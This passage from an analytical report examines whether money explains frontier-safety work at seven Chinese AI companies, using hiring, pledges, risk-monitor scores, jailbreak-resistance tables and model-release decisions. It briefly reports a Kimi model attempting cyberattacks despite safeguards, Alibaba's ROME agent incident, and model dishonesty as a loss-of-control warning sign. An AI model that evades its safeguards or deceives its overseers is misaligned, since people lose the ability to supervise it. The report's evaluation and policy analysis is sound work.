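The giants were hiring in more areas than the startups. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to supply chains, since a large platform company already knows how to get physical products made, and partly to the freedom to make big research bets. The second reason amounts to financial slack. Alibaba can pay people to work on voice assistants for cars without knowing whether the products will ever make money.

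Safety is not one of the eight areas, which are mostly about products, but this doesn't mean that nobody was hiring for it. ByteDance advertised an internship on its Responsible AI team in May 2026, a month before the study. Wu and colleagues don't count safety jobs at any company. They describe Anthropic as "big on AI safety" when comparing the characters of American labs, but say nothing similar about any Chinese lab.

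If companies use spare money for research with uncertain returns, the giants could have spent some of theirs on frontier safety as easily as on robots. Their wider range of jobs shows that they had money for speculative work, but not how much of that money, if any, went to safety.

Zhipu is a less clear case because it was hiring in six of the eight areas. Two of its advertisements were for robotics jobs in X-Lab, a new unit that explores unfamiliar research directions. Six months earlier, the company had less than a year's worth of cash. Some of the money it raised by listing may have paid for X-Lab. If so, Zhipu could afford some speculative research by June 2026, and could have used the salaries it was offering roboticists to hire two people to test for biological risks.

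The companies' hiring habits may also make some safety work harder. Nearly a fifth of the Chinese labs' engineering jobs were for students and recent graduates, and the labs asked for 1.6 years of experience on average, compared with 5.5 at the American ones. Talented graduates can do good interpretability research, but a company used to recruiting on campus may not know where to find the experienced biologists it needs to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Both giants and startups seem to have this problem, and either could get around it by paying outside experts, as Zhipu did when it hired security firms to test GLM-5.3.

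### Which companies signed safety pledges

Zhipu was the only one of the seven to originally sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which governments and companies announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. MiniMax was probably one of the four. Moonshot and the giants do not appear to have signed.

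Signatories promised to develop a safety framework for severe risks. In the early frameworks that METR compared, a developer tests its model's full capabilities, usually during training as well as before and after release. It also sets conditions for halting development or deployment if its safeguards are not good enough.

Zhipu had published no such framework two years after it signed. Neither had the French company Mistral, so the failure is not limited to China or to companies under chip controls. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all have frameworks. However, the Future of Life Institute criticizes some of these for lacking measurable thresholds, and says four of the five companies have weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Zhipu could therefore have met the formal requirement with a fairly modest document.

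Two of the seven companies, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed the Chinese industry's own commitments of December 2024, as did DeepSeek. Signatures by the other five are unconfirmed. It is also unconfirmed whether any of the seven signed a further set of industry commitments from February 2026, so neither set helps much in comparing giants with startups.

The limited evidence on pledges does not favour the giants. Zhipu signed the more demanding international pledge in 2024, when it was short of money, and none of the richer companies seems to have signed it. But signing requires little of a company. A startup that hopes to sell abroad can also gain more from being listed beside Google and OpenAI than Alibaba or Tencent can, since those two are already well known. Zhipu's signature is therefore better evidence of how it wanted to be seen abroad in 2024 than of the work it did afterwards.

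### How Concordia AI's risk monitor works

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests the models themselves, so unlike comparisons of papers, staff and pledges, it works even when companies say little about their work. The first edition, from late 2025, covered 15 developers around the world and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control.

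The platform gives each model a capability score and a safety score for each kind of risk. The biology capability tests include finding the mistakes in a laboratory procedure and planning a cloning experiment. The biology safety tests measure how often a model refuses harmful questions. A separate test checks how well models resist 31 ways of disguising a forbidden request. For loss of control, the platform treats dishonesty as one warning sign, because a model that misrepresents its abilities or intentions would be harder to supervise.

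A risk index combines the scores and is high for a model that is both capable and poorly safeguarded. If two models have the same ability to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the one that refuses gets a lower index than the one that answers. A model with very little knowledge of viruses has a low index whether it refuses or answers.

This last feature matters for comparing companies because a falling index can mean that a developer has improved its safeguards, but a low one can also mean that its models are weak. Using the safety score alone avoids this problem but brings back another, since anyone can strip the refusals out of an open-weight model. Neither number measures how much work a company put into safety.

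According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, which summarises the first edition, the highest index for any model rose over the previous year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. The indices of Alibaba's Qwen models and MiniMax's models for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry rose sharply early in the year and then declined. Tencent's Hunyuan models got steadily worse on biology, where their index rose steeply.

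A giant and a startup had similar results, while another giant did worse than both on biology. At the time, MiniMax had not yet listed and Tencent was making more than $20 billion a year. This pattern doesn't fit well with the idea that richer companies build safer models, though part of Hunyuan's rise may just reflect greater knowledge of biology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had consistently low indices. Their model families were also the only ones that always scored above 80 out of 100 against disguised requests, a level no Chinese company, rich or poor, consistently reached.

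Safeguards on biology were weak across the industry. Only 15% of models refused more than four-fifths of one set of harmful biology questions, and 35% refused fewer than one-fifth. A company could have stood out by training its models to refuse these questions more reliably, which takes little computing power compared with the original training.

The main findings of the 2026 editions cover the field as a whole and don't separate the giants from the startups. The comparison of particular Chinese companies therefore depends on the 2025 edition, which dates from before the startups raised most of their money. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that rise could come from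 changes in the tests, because Concordia had moved to version 2.0 of the platform in July.

The split that Concordia AI found in May fits what the seven companies have been doing. Chinese companies' customers, regulators and foreign critics care about misuse, which refusals and filters reduce. Hardly anyone outside the research community presses the companies on loss of control.

### Jailbreak tests on named models

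In November 2025 Holistic AI, a company that sells tools for testing and managing AI, compared several Chinese models with American ones. It measured how often each model responded safely and how often it resisted jailbreaks. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* gives results for four models from three of the seven companies.

| Model | Company | Safe responses | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
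| MiniMax M2 (Thinking) | MiniMax | over 99% | 100% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B Instruct | Alibaba | 94% | 84% |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | 87% | 32% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | Moonshot | 81% | 42% |

MiniMax, which had not yet listed on the stock market, resisted every jailbreak, as did Anthropic's Claude. Moonshot, another startup with a comfortable reserve of cash, resisted fewer than half. Alibaba's two models are 52 points apart, and differences in wealth can't explain that gap because the same rich parent paid for both. Alibaba's safety training may have improved after QwQ-32B, the older model, or the company may take more care with some models than with others.

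MiniMax's result is impressive but mainly evidence of good product safety, which a maker of companion apps needs anyway. It doesn't show whether MiniMax has ever tested what information about weapons M2 can provide. A perfect score also suggests the jailbreaks were not very hard. Moonshot's low score looks more significant because British and American government testers later found that the safeguards on Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

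### Chinese government tests that hide the names

Chinese state bodies test far more domestic models than Holistic AI did, but they often don't publish which company got which result. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which published the 2024 commitments, mostly reports its safety results without naming the companies, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing about AI.

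CAICT did name the companies whose models it tested in July 2025. The 15 models were nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. This is the same narrow selection as in the Future of Life Institute's index, with one giant and one startup out of the seven. Since only two of the models were DeepSeek's, whenever CAICT reports that more than two failed at something, at least one of those must have come from Alibaba or Zhipu.

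A state-affiliated think tank also tested models that write code and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to *AI Safety in China*. The finding came months before Zhipu and Moonshot said publicly that they were worried about their models' hacking skills. It is useful evidence about the industry, but a result about "most" models doesn't show whether the giants' models had better safeguards.

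Keeping the names hidden may encourage more companies to take part. CAICT invites companies to register for its tests, and one that expects to do badly may stay away if newspapers could report its result. With anonymous results, it can find and fix its weaknesses privately. However, customers can't use the results to avoid weak models, and a company that ignores a bad result faces no public consequences. If CAICT published named results a year late, companies would have time to fix problems and outsiders could still compare the companies.

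### All seven companies

The table below combines these results with the companies' main frontier-safety steps. "Unknown" and "no result" mean that evidence is missing, not that the value is zero. The jailbreak column gives Holistic AI's results. "Chinese" under pledges means the industry commitments of December 2024.

| Company | Index score | Extreme-risk papers, 2023 to May 2026 | Safety staff | Pledges signed | Jailbreaks resisted, 2025 | Clearest frontier-safety step |
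|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 4 | Two teams, size unknown | Chinese | 84% and 32% | Published the ROME incident (December 2025) |
| ByteDance | Not graded | Not counted | Ten posts advertised; existing number unknown | Unconfirmed | No result | Created an alignment and severe-risk department (October 2026) |
| Tencent | Not graded | Not counted; at least one joint paper | Unknown | Unconfirmed | No result | Left hacking material out of Hy4's training data (November 2026) |
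| Baidu | Not graded | Not counted | Unknown | Unconfirmed | No result | None known |
| Zhipu | 0.88 | 0 | "10+", on product safety | Seoul and Chinese | No result | Tested GLM-5.3 for hacking and delayed its weights by two weeks (August 2026) |
| Moonshot | Not graded | Not counted | Unknown | Unconfirmed | 42% | Cut hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training and measured the effect (October 2026) |
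| MiniMax | Not graded | Not counted | Unknown | Seoul, probably; Chinese unconfirmed | 100% | None known |

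## Whether money or something else explains the differences

Wealth does not reliably predict which of the seven companies do frontier-safety work. The startups Moonshot and Zhipu have done at least as much publicly known work as Alibaba, while Baidu, which could easily pay for some, has done none that is publicly known. This counts against the strong version of the economic explanation, under which the giants should do clearly more than the startups.

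The evidence fits the weaker claim, that a poor company will do little safety work, but doesn't support it strongly. Zhipu was plainly short of money in 2024 and 2025 and isn't known to have done anything substantial in those years. But it is only one company, and most of the rich ones also did little.

### How little seven companies can prove

If money made no difference, the four giants would take the top four places in a ranking of the seven companies by chance one time in 35, or 2.9% of the time. The three startups taking the top three places would have been just as striking, and counting both outcomes doubles the chance to 5.7%. Even a perfect split would therefore have missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

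Using several measures makes this worse. Someone who ranks the companies separately on papers, staff, tests, pledges and release decisions has five chances to find the giants on top. If the five rankings were unrelated to one another, at least one would place every giant above every other company about 13% of the time by luck.

The actual record is far from a perfect split. One defensible ranking, based on the substance of what each company has done, puts Moonshot first, followed by Zhipu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, with Baidu and MiniMax tied for last. If wealth didn't matter, the startups would rank at least this high 23% of the time. Someone who values ByteDance's new department more than Zhipu's two-week delay would swap those two, which raises the figure to 34%. So the ranking shows neither the large advantage for the giants that the strong version predicts nor an advantage for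 the startups.

Even seven is too high a count of independent cases, because the companies hire one another's staff, some own shares in others, and they all watch what their rivals release. Tencent left hacking material out of Hy4's training data within weeks of Moonshot's similar announcement. Tencent may have decided this independently, but if it was following Moonshot, the two companies are closer to one case than two.

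### Papers divided by budget and by staff

Alibaba published four papers on extreme risks and Zhipu published none, but Alibaba's research budget was about 25 times Zhipu's. A company with Zhipu's budget that published as many of these papers per yuan as Alibaba would have produced 0.16 papers on average over the same period, and would have had about an 85% chance of producing none.

A single overlooked paper from Zhipu would reverse the ranking by papers per yuan, giving Zhipu about six times as many as Alibaba, though Alibaba would still lead four to one in total papers. The Future of Life Institute's search could easily have missed one paper, particularly a Chinese one.

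Dividing by the whole research budget is unfair to Alibaba, however, because much of that money goes to cloud software, shopping and logistics. Dividing by spending on AI models would be fairer, but Alibaba doesn't publish that figure. Zhipu, with one paper, would still rank ahead of Alibaba on papers relative to spending as long as Alibaba spent more than about 16% of its research budget on AI models.

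Staff numbers can mislead in the same way. Zhipu's "10+" safety staff are about 1% of its workforce. A giant with 10,000 engineers would need roughly 100 to match that share, so ten new posts at ByteDance would equal Zhipu's team in number and fall far short of it in proportion. (ByteDance also transferred existing staff to its department, so its real total is higher.)

Adjusting dangerous-capability evaluations for company size makes less sense, because a flagship model needs much the same tests whoever built it. A small company has to pay for them out of a smaller budget. This supports the economic explanation, so the cost of such a programme is worth working out.

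### What ten safety engineers would cost

Company accounts give a rough idea of pay. Zhipu's average cost per employee in 2025 was about 1.25 million yuan, including shares. MiniMax's was about $250,000 (1.75 million yuan) a year, based on the first half of 2026. Specialists in AI safety may cost much more, so the last row of the table uses five times Zhipu's average. Zhipu spent about 3.2 billion yuan on research in 2025, and Alibaba spent about 57 billion in the year to March 2025.

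| Yearly pay per engineer | Ten engineers | Share of Zhipu's research spending | Share of Alibaba's research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 million yuan | 12.5 million yuan | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| 1.75 million yuan | 17.5 million yuan | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| 6.25 million yuan | 62.5 million yuan | 2.0% | 0.1% |

Even the most expensive team would have cost Zhipu only 2% of its research spending, but the company had about ten months of cash that year and might have refused because of the cost. The same team would take 0.1% of Alibaba's budget, so cost could not have been a reason to refuse there.

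### Computing may be the tighter limit

At an assumed $5 an hour, running one AI chip all year costs about $44,000, or 307,000 yuan. Running about 40 chips costs as much as ten engineers on Zhipu's average pay. A team that ran 512 chips all year would spend around 157 million yuan, which is 5% of Zhipu's 2025 research spending and less than 0.3% of Alibaba's.

Many useful tests cost far less. Anthropic's researchers got GLM-5.3-Flash to build a working attack on the Chrome browser for about $20 at Zhipu's prices. If other attempts cost about the same, a thousand would cost $20,000. Retraining a large model is expensive, for instance to make a version that doesn't refuse requests, or to train it twice and compare the results, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

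The rental price also understates the cost to a company that has run out of chips. In the spring, Zhipu could not serve all its would-be customers. If it moved 1% of the computing it uses to serve customers to safety tests, it would lose about 1% of its online sales, or roughly $14 million a year at August's pace. That is about eight times the pay of ten average engineers, but only a little over 2% of what Zhipu was spending on research by then.

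A shortage of chips is therefore a better excuse than a shortage of cash, and it applies to some rich companies as well. But the chip shortage may be easing. Graylin and colleagues describe scarce computing in China as "a managed condition rather than a crisis", and expect more domestic chip clusters and better access to Nvidia hardware abroad by the end of 2026. They also think Zhipu could use its new capital to reserve capacity on Huawei machines, so money can ease the shortage somewhat. If chips are the main obstacle, testing should increase noticeably as these supplies arrive in 2027.

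### Before and after the new money

The startups' funding in 2026 allows a different comparison, between each company and its own past.

| 2026 | New money | Changes in safety practice | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Zhipu and MiniMax list | | |
| April | | | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability |
| May | Moonshot raises over $2 billion | | |
| June | | None: Zhipu releases GLM-5.2's weights without a delay | Commerce Ministry holds talks on advanced models |
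| July | Moonshot raises $3.5 billion, MiniMax about $2 billion | None: Moonshot releases Kimi K3's weights on schedule | British and American tests of K3; US sanctions threat |
| August | | Zhipu delays GLM-5.3's weights | |
| September | Zhipu seeks $5 billion | | Regulator's warning on loss of control; new national safety framework; US–China dialogue on AI |
| October | Moonshot raises more | ByteDance creates its safety department; Moonshot cuts hacking material | Draft export controls |
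| November | | Tencent releases Hy4, trained without hacking material | |

At first sight, the timing supports the strong version. Zhipu took its clearest precaution seven months after it listed, and Moonshot took one three months after its July round. Hiring people and planning the work might take about that long.

The giants are a useful control group because none of them went from poor to rich in 2026. Two of the three startups took a clear new safety step between August and November, and so did two of the four giants, including ByteDance, whose profit was falling. If four of the seven companies had acted for reasons unrelated to money, there would have been a 63% chance that at least two of them were startups.

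The evidence from Zhipu and Moonshot also points away from money. Zhipu already had the proceeds of its listing when it released GLM-5.2's weights without a delay in June. By August it had no large new source of cash, but its next model scored more than twice as high on a test of developing attacks. Moonshot had most of its new money in July and released K3 anyway. It made its cut after extra training had greatly raised the model's hacking scores. At both companies, the model's ability changed much more than the company's cash between the release without a precaution and the release with one.

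MiniMax got the money, but as far as outsiders can tell, it didn't get a model that was unusually good at hacking. It isn't known to have taken any comparable step since its January listing. This again suggests a model's ability matters more than money, although MiniMax may have run tests privately.

These causes are difficult to separate because a stronger model produces most of them. It attracts customers, who in turn attract investors. It is also more useful to hackers, which worries governments at home and abroad. In July, Kimi K3's success brought Moonshot a $3.5 billion funding round, an examination by two foreign governments and a threat of American sanctions. Any safety work that followed could be a response to any of the three.

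After Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, a coalition of 76 technology companies published a letter supporting open-weight models, Uren reports. American firms had come to depend on Chinese open-weight models, so Moonshot could reasonably doubt that Washington would sanction it.

### Rules that reward content control

Before offering generative AI to the Chinese public, a company must submit a security assessment that runs to more than 100 pages. The assessment covers where the training data came from and the model's results on content-safety tests, according to Lawfare. Companies had registered 748 services by the end of 2025.

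If these rules determine what companies do, we would expect giants and startups alike to have thorough content filters and do little frontier-safety work. This describes the seven companies well until mid-2026. Under this explanation, money still matters indirectly, because a 100-page assessment takes a startup about as much work as it takes a giant, which leaves the startup with fewer safety staff for anything else. Zhipu's small team, which listed only product safety among its tasks, may be an example.

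But the rules can't explain the precautions that Zhipu, Moonshot and Tencent took in the second half of 2026, since no binding rule required them. Official advice doesn't explain the timing well either. The non-binding framework of September 2025 already covered the abuse of open models and loss of control, as Sheehan and Singer describe, but none of the seven companies visibly changed a release until nearly a year later.

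Binding rules may become stricter as Chinese models improve. According to a history of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Beijing tends to loosen its rules when it feels technologically behind and tighten them when it feels strong. In April 2023, for example, regulators drafted a rule that would have required all training data and output to be true and accurate. China was then trying to catch up with ChatGPT, and its economy was weak. Scholars objected, Baidu and other companies lobbied, and regulators published a milder version that July. Chinese models are now much closer to the frontier, though the weak economy still gives Beijing a reason to regulate its AI companies lightly.

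### What company leaders believe

If leaders' beliefs matter most, a company whose founder fears extreme risks should do more safety work than its rivals, whether it is rich or poor, and that work should change when its leadership changes. This would explain large differences between companies with similar finances. This explanation also fits the Western record, where Anthropic has published far more on extreme risks than the much more profitable Meta.

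Leaders' expectations of artificial general intelligence explain the general lack of interest in safety research at Chinese companies better than they explain the differences between companies. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese labs think of artificial general intelligence as software "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Loss of control was largely absent from the labs' priorities. A leader who expects software that does office work very well has less reason to fund research on deception than one who expects a system that could escape human control.

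Explaining the seven companies' safety work by their leaders' beliefs risks circular reasoning, because there is hardly any evidence of what those leaders privately think apart from the work itself. Their public statements don't help much. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), a newsletter from an American think tank, reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering". A Chinese executive who agreed with Amodei would have had good reason to keep quiet. Executives can more safely call for human control of AI, because Xi Jinping did so himself during his visit to Washington that month.

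### What customers want

Customers' demands predict the kind of safety work better than the amount. Companion apps need protection for minors, and businesses that use agents want clear permissions. MiniMax's duties and ByteDance's work on agents both fit this pattern.

Demand for open models often discourages safeguards. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues that companies around the world want cheap AI they can control, and that few American developers offer it. Her example is Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 after it was broken into because American models had refused to help. A customer with that experience will look for a model that refuses less often. Moonshot and Zhipu therefore have a commercial reason to keep their safeguards loose, and raising money does not weaken it.

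A lack of money may still affect safety by pushing companies to publish their weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* explains that open releases help Chinese startups attract investment and talent, and that a shortage of chips makes it hard for them to serve users while they train the next model. If so, startups should rely less on open weights as they get richer. But Zhipu and Moonshot have raised billions and so far still publish the weights of very capable models. Tencent also publishes weights, though it doesn't need the investors.

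### Universities and state laboratories

Companies may also do little safety research because other organizations already do it. According to EconoTimes, Concordia AI identified 28 key groups in Chinese frontier-safety research, 20 of them at universities. The government-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory helped write about one paper in ten. If that share held in April 2026, the laboratory contributed to about six papers that month.

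If this explanation is right, rich and poor companies alike will publish little under their own names and will often work with academics. Tencent's study with Tsinghua University and Zhipu's use of university partners to test GLM-5.3 both fit that pattern. The explanation might also account for why the Future of Life Institute counted no extreme-risk papers from Zhipu, which came out of Tsinghua.

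The universities' output is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the money explanation, because academics have much less money than Alibaba. Independent researchers outside established institutions have even less. Nick Corvino, whose essay on the subject EconoTimes cites, says they have "basically no money".

But a university can't replace a company's own tests before release. Graylin and colleagues point out that a serious evaluation needs access to saved versions of the model, its internal activity and the systems that run it, all of which belong to the developer. Reliance on outside researchers can reasonably explain a lack of papers, but not why a company would test nothing itself or why it wouldn't give the outsiders early access.

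### The Commerce Ministry and model releases

In June and early July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce met with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both open and closed. Three people familiar with the talks described them to Reuters, whose report The Straits Times published as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The state planning agency also took part. Officials discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology a national security offence and restricting who may fund domestic AI startups. Restricting investors would reduce the startups' financial slack without affecting the giants' profits.

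The officials seem to have worried at least as much about losing technology as about what the models could do. According to two of the sources, they also feared that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against China. But a government that wants to control releases needs to know what a model can do, so a company that expects to be asked has a reason to test its models' hacking ability.

A group of Chinese legal experts had already proposed a tiered system in May. Basic open-source tools would need only a simple filing, and more advanced ones would go through a security review. Developers could not publish the most sensitive models, or could offer them only inside China. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* also says Beijing may introduce tiers of this kind.

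Soon after Xi's conference speech in July, Schaefer guessed on Trivium China's podcast that regulators would compromise by letting a company offer a new model online at once but requiring it to pass a strict security assessment before publishing the weights. A few weeks later Zhipu did almost exactly this with GLM-5.3, on a smaller scale and without any public order. Zhipu, which had been in the ministry's meetings, may have been showing officials that it could manage its own releases, or trying out a procedure it expected to become compulsory. There is no direct evidence of either motive, and the model's hacking scores alone could explain the decision.

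If the talks caused the changes, the companies that attended should have changed more than the others. Of the three companies reported to have attended, ByteDance and Zhipu took new steps and Alibaba did not, as far as is known. Of the four not reported to have attended, Moonshot and Tencent took steps and Baidu and MiniMax did not. This split of two out of three against two out of four is the same as the one between startups and giants, and equally uninformative. Other companies may also have attended, since the sources named only some of those present.

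On 16 October the ministry published draft rules that would add 40 technologies to the list of exports that are banned or need permission. Of these, 23 relate to AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and restrict tools that find software flaws, according to ChinaTechNews.com's report on Kimi K3.1 Pro.

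Most AI technology would remain freely exportable under the draft. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) lists large exemptions for access through apps, websites and developer interfaces, and for technology that is already public. Open-source exports would get a simpler licence. The ministry took comments until 15 November, but companies had to register certain transfers from the day it published the draft. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column, reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing could stop the flow of open models but does not intend to do so now.

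These rules would put more pressure on a company that publishes weights than on one that sells access. ByteDance could keep offering Seed2.1 abroad through its cloud, while Moonshot would have to consider whether a downloadable model counted as a restricted hacking tool. Whatever their finances, the open-weight startups therefore have a stronger reason than most giants to limit cyber abilities, though the rules give them much less reason to study deception or loss of control.

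The quality of the tests would then matter a great deal. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from CNAS, another American think tank, warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, some decisions about open models may be wrong. It also warns that an open model that passes a badly designed test spreads around the world.

### The best case for money

One could still argue that money matters, but only once leaders or regulators want the work done. Until 2026 hardly anyone with power over these companies asked for frontier-safety work, so the giants' billions made no difference. When the demand came, how well each company could respond began to depend on how much money it had to spare.

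Several events fit this account. ByteDance could promise its safety researchers as much computing as its model teams get. Moonshot, with billions in new funding, could afford to train a version of a huge model that it never meant to release. Zhipu is perhaps the best example. It signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, when it was short of cash, and took its first clear precaution only after it went public, which is much what one would expect from a company that wanted to do the work but had to wait for the money.

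Money explains Alibaba's case less well. The company had the money, took part in the ministry's talks and had a warning sign from its own ROME agent, yet it has announced nothing comparable to the steps its rivals took that autumn. Money could still matter if Alibaba's leaders didn't want the work done, but if we judge what leaders want by what their companies do, that explanation would fit any result.

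To judge whether a company was willing to do safety work, we need a sign of willingness that comes before the work. One such sign is the commitment Zhipu signed in Seoul, which promised a safety framework. Two years later Zhipu had not published one, although it had by then raised hundreds of millions of dollars and a few people could have written the document in a few weeks. A lack of money might explain why Zhipu delayed expensive tests, but it can't explain the missing framework.

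A compulsory security review before the release of model weights would make a better test, because all seven companies would face the same requirement. A giant could wait three months for approval while its other businesses brought in revenue. A startup that depends on each new model to win customers and investors would lose much more from the wait, and would be tempted to do the minimum. If the giants tested thoroughly and the startups didn't, that would be the first good evidence from China for the economic explanation.
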